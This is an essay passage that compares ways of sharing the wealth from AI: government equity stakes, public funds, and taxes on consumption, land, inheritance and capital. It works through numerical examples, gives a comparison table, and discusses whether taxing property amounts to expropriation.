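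President Trump also liked the idea of public stakes. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he said in June the government might take them in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI was willing to donate shares to a public fund, while Anthropic stayed out. Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives suggested that every leading American developer give 5 percent of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI може передати частину компанії у власність адміністрації Трампа*, but it wasn't clear whether the others would agree. As of early October 2026, both the 5 percent and the 50 percent plans were still proposals. Trump had also ordered officials in 2025 to plan a national wealth fund, but Prospect notes that the government runs a deficit, so it would have to borrow to buy shares at the market price.

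The difference between 5 and 50 percent matters a great deal to shareholders but less to everyone else. If the three owners keep their titles and only the first owner's firms grow, she ends up with 99,970 units. If a fund owned 5 percent of those firms and divided its stake equally among the three, she would have about 96,600 and the third owner would have about 1,670 instead of 5. With a 50 percent stake, she would have about 66,600 and he would have about 16,700. Either stake would put him far above his old floor.

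Neither plan has a baseline that protects old wealth. Both take a fraction of the company's current value, including value that recent investors have paid for. If the state takes half of the first owner's 70 units and the growth never comes, she is left with 35, well below her floor. A government could avoid this by asking for warrants, which are rights to buy new shares later at today's price. A warrant is worth nothing if the company shrinks and almost as much as a share if the company grows a thousandfold. Warrants would still lower today's share price, because investors have already paid for some chance of that growth.

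Supporters of an American fund point to Norway, whose oil fund manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen according to Prospect. But the Norwegian state owned the oil under the seabed before any company drilled for it, whereas AI companies' shares already have owners. Norway also taxes oil profits at 78 percent, which companies accept partly because they can deduct their costs and the state refunds much of their losses. If an investor backs a hundred AI companies and ninety-nine fail, a levy on the survivor refunds none of those losses. Sanders replies that AI firms owe the public something because they built their models on public research and on what everyone has written. If that is right, part of the levy repays a debt, though nobody has shown that the debt amounts to half of every company.

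The reliability of a public fund depends on the politicians who control it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no right to the rest unless the legislature voted for it. A government that owns half of an AI company also has a conflict of interest as its regulator, because it loses money whenever it delays an unsafe product.

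People could own the shares individually instead. In the discussion with Patel, Imas favours this over a basic income because people who live on a government cheque depend on whoever is in power. But shares take years to pay off, so he expects governments to need other measures first. One is a negative income tax, which could help people from the day it becomes law. The state pays people with low incomes and reduces the payment as they earn more. Trammell would raise money with a broad tax, buy shares at the market price and hand them out. He hopes populists won't expropriate one company just because it is well known.

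The United States already has a small scheme of this kind. A 2025 law gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028, in an account that must hold funds tracking American shares. The money comes from the Treasury, so AI companies' owners keep everything they have. If share prices rose a thousandfold, each child would have $1 million. But someone born in 2024 gets no deposit from the government, and the funds can't hold shares in an AI developer until it lists them.

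### Taxing spending, land and inheritances

A government that buys shares instead of demanding them has to raise the money, and a tax on consumption does the least harm to saving. Suppose an owner has 100 units that earn 30 percent a year, and the state takes a fifth of whatever she spends. She can buy 80 units' worth of goods today or 104 units' worth in a year, so waiting still gets her 30 percent more, as it would without the tax. If the state instead takes a fifth of her returns, waiting a year gets her only 24 percent more.

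A consumption tax leaves every property title intact but reduces what existing wealth can buy. If the three owners spend all their 70, 25 and 5 units, the state collects 20 and can return 6.67 to each. The first owner can then buy 62.67 units of goods, the second 26.67 and the third 10.67. The first owner falls short of her floor, though a little growth would make up the difference.

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But they object that it wouldn't stop a few savers from ending up with all the capital, because a family that reinvests everything pays nothing. Rich families could also put off spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. thezvi sees a further problem if AI systems are allowed to own property. They don't consume as people do, so the tax would fall mainly on humans and help the AI systems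 outgrow them. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which argues for giving AI systems property rights, would tax very large fortunes whether humans or AI systems own them.

Trammell and Patel also suggest making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth, as American foundations must spend 5 percent a year. Nobody could then get ahead simply by saving everything. thezvi expects this to make owners waste resources on an enormous scale. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as spending, since a rich owner could present an investment, such as a research laboratory, as a hobby.

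A tax on land and other natural resources causes less waste, because owners can't move a field abroad and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. But the state can't take more than the land earns. If an acre earns its owner $50 a year and the tax is $60, she is better off giving the acre away. Owners of natural resources receive about 5 percent of income for them, excluding city land, which is valuable mostly because other people live nearby. Trammell and Patel conclude that a resource tax can't contain inequality while the other 95 percent goes to people and machines. They expect the resource share to rise towards 100 percent if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world, but that may take a long time.

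Imas also thinks a land tax would raise too little. He is probably right about the early transition, but even a small share of a very large economy would fund a generous income floor. After thousandfold growth, 5 percent of income would be 50 times today's total income.

For a landowner, however, this is one of the harshest taxes. The price of land depends on the rent that buyers expect to collect, so a tax that takes nearly all the rent destroys nearly all the price. A farmer whose savings are in her land would lose them, even though she would still own the land. In 1848, John Stuart Mill suggested valuing all land at the outset, exempting that value, and taxing only later increases. Britain tried something similar in 1909 with a 20 percent tax on increases in land value, but valuing the land cost more than the tax raised, and Parliament repealed it in 1920. A modern state could value land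 far more cheaply, perhaps with the help of AI.

An inheritance tax takes nothing from a person while she is alive. Trammell and Patel favour it because people care less about their heirs' spending than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. The tax should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances, subsidise small ones, and perhaps give every baby some capital. thezvi replies that with such advanced technology the rich may stop dying. Until that happens, the tax would at least reach one generation of owners, unless they had already put their fortunes into trusts that never pass to an heir.

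### Taxing capital itself

Trammell and Patel mainly recommend a steep tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. They think only redistributing capital can keep ownership, and the power that comes with it, spread among many people. They admit that such a tax would hurt the economy more than it would today, because once growth comes from accumulating machines, a fall in saving slows growth permanently.

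Suppose machines worth 100 units earn 30 percent a year and their owners reinvest everything. After 30 years, the owners have about 262,000 units. If the state takes a fifth of the returns and the public spends it, the capital grows by 24 percent a year and reaches about 63,500 units, less than a quarter as much. But the tax then brings in about 3,800 units a year, 38 times all the wealth there was at the start. A society that mainly cares about the living standard of its poorest members could accept the slower growth. It could also avoid some of the loss by putting part of the revenue into a public fund that buys machines.

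Owners may also move their capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She can't easily move a factory, but she can build all her new ones in the other country. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after a little over eight years. At a 100 percent return, this takes less than a year. The shift is faster when capital wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, because she can put the replacements anywhere. AI chips, for example, lose perhaps 30 percent of their value a year. Robot factories also won't need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's borders.

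The remedy is for countries to set similar taxes and punish those that don't. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. This worked because Switzerland was the more dependent of the two countries. In an automated economy, a tax haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. thezvi is less worried about this on Earth, because the major powers could block transfers and force smaller countries to comply if they wanted to. He doubts that anyone could collect a tax from a distant galaxy.

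Albrecht makes a different objection, that even if every country imposed the same tax, savers could respond by saving less, and workers would bear the cost. The argument depends on how readily people supply capital. Suppose the first machine in an economy adds $19 a year to output, the second adds $18, the third $17, and so on. Savers will pay for any machine that earns them at least $5 a year, so they buy 15. They receive $75 a year, and workers get the other $105 that the machines add.

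Now the state taxes each machine at $5 a year. Savers still require $5 for themselves, so they buy only the 10 machines that each add at least $10 of output. Output from machines falls from $180 to $145. Savers receive $50, which is still $5 per machine, while the state receives $50 and workers $45. Even if the state gives all its revenue to the workers, they have $95 instead of the $105 they had before the tax.

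Albrecht thinks this problem would be worse in the future that Trammell and Patel describe, where capital is plentiful and mobile. His argument is strong while machines still raise wages. It is much weaker once wages are a negligible part of income, because the tax can then take little from workers and its harm is slower growth. So the right tax may change during the transition. Taxing capital heavily too early could hurt workers, but a government that waits until wages have vanished may no longer need to listen to them. A government could pass a heavy capital tax now that takes effect only when capital's share of income reaches, say, 80 percent, though a later government could repeal it.

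The calculation also assumes that savers have time to adjust. They can choose not to build new machines but can't undo the ones they have already built, so a surprise tax on existing capital raises money without reducing the amount of that capital. This tempts governments to promise that they will do it only once, which worried Bentham. In the discussion with Imas and Trammell, Patel doubts that a wealth tax of 0.5 percent would stay that low, since income tax also began at low rates. Investors who expect the rate to rise will invest less before it does.

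A Californian health workers' union proposed a one-off tax of this kind in late 2025. It would take 5 percent of the wealth of anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The fixed date stops billionaires from avoiding the tax by moving after the vote, but they had several weeks to leave before that date. thezvi doesn't object to taxing the vast fortunes of the future if governments can manage it, but thinks this plan would ruin San Francisco as a centre of technology. Founders whose wealth consists of shares they can't yet sell would owe money they don't have. Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the plan.

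The next table compares the main proposals from the point of view of someone who already owns property.

| Proposal | Baseline | Who pays | Title | Floor | Share | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open investment | None needed | Buyers of shares | Kept | Kept | Kept, except for what she sells | Companies and their home government |
| Gift of 5% of shares | None | AI shareholders | Kept, but diluted | Slightly lower until growth comes | Slightly lower | Companies |
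| Levy of 50% in shares | None | AI shareholders | Kept, but diluted | Lost unless the company's value doubles | Half as large | Legislature and courts |
| Consumption tax | Start date | Anyone who spends | Kept | Lower until growth or a rebate makes up for it | Falls slowly, if at all, for big savers | Legislature |
| Natural resource tax | Could exempt present values | Owners of land and minerals | Kept | Landowners may lose it | Falls for landowners | Legislature |
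| Inheritance tax | Exempt amount | Heirs | Kept for life | Kept for life | Falls at each death | Legislature, and ideally other countries |
| Yearly capital tax | Exempt amount | Large owners | Kept, though she may have to sell assets | Kept if returns exceed the tax and her spending | Falls every year | Most large economies |

### Whether a tax is expropriation

Owners don't individually consent to a tax or get full compensation for it, so every tax looks like expropriation. thezvi treats heavy taxes on wealth as a mild failure to respect private property. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel recommend such taxes while assuming property will be safe forever.

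In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), the philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that income before tax has no moral standing of its own. Suppose a shareholder makes $1 million before tax and pays $300,000. On their view, the $1 million was never hers, though most people would say the state has taken $300,000 of her money. She could earn it only because there were courts, company law, a currency and police, all of which depend on taxes. The law that gives her the shares and the law that taxes them belong to one system, and she owns the $700,000 that the whole system leaves her. Murphy and Nagel therefore judge a tax by whether the whole system, including its taxes, is just, rather than by how much of her pre-tax income the state takes.

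The argument is a good reply to the claim that a tax is theft simply because it is a tax. It doesn't show that any particular tax is fair, and the need for some taxes doesn't establish that owners have no claims before tax. People often respect possession without a state, as Hume and Friedman explain, and the police and courts that protect the shareholder cost far less than $300,000 of every million. Someone who believes in natural rights can accept that she owes her share of that cost but deny that she owes more.

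Nozick gave the best-known argument on that side. He wrote that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", because taking the pay for ten hours of work is like making someone work ten hours for others. Full automation makes that comparison much weaker. If an owner's machines earn money while she sleeps, taxing it takes none of her hours. Nozick would still say that she is entitled to the proceeds of what she justly owns, but he would have to defend this without comparing the tax to forced labour.

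Even on Murphy and Nagel's view, owners can make Bentham's complaint that a sudden change in the rules upsets their plans. A tax that applies to everyone at a known rate, announced before people invest, upsets plans much less than a demand for half of a few named companies. Predictability can matter more than the size of the tax. Norway's 78 percent tax disturbs oil investors' plans less than a surprise 5 percent levy would.

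In the United States, Congress can tax income at high rates without compensating anyone, but the Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled on a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, as much as 47 percent in one year, to keep prices up. It held that this was a taking and that the growers were owed the value of the raisins, even though the government could have limited their sales without paying. A levy in shares, the most intrusive proposal, resembles the raisin programme more than an ordinary tax does. Its defenders could answer that the company would issue new shares, so shareholders would keep the ones they have. If the courts rejected that argument, the government would have to pay for its $7 trillion of shares, as in an ordinary purchase.
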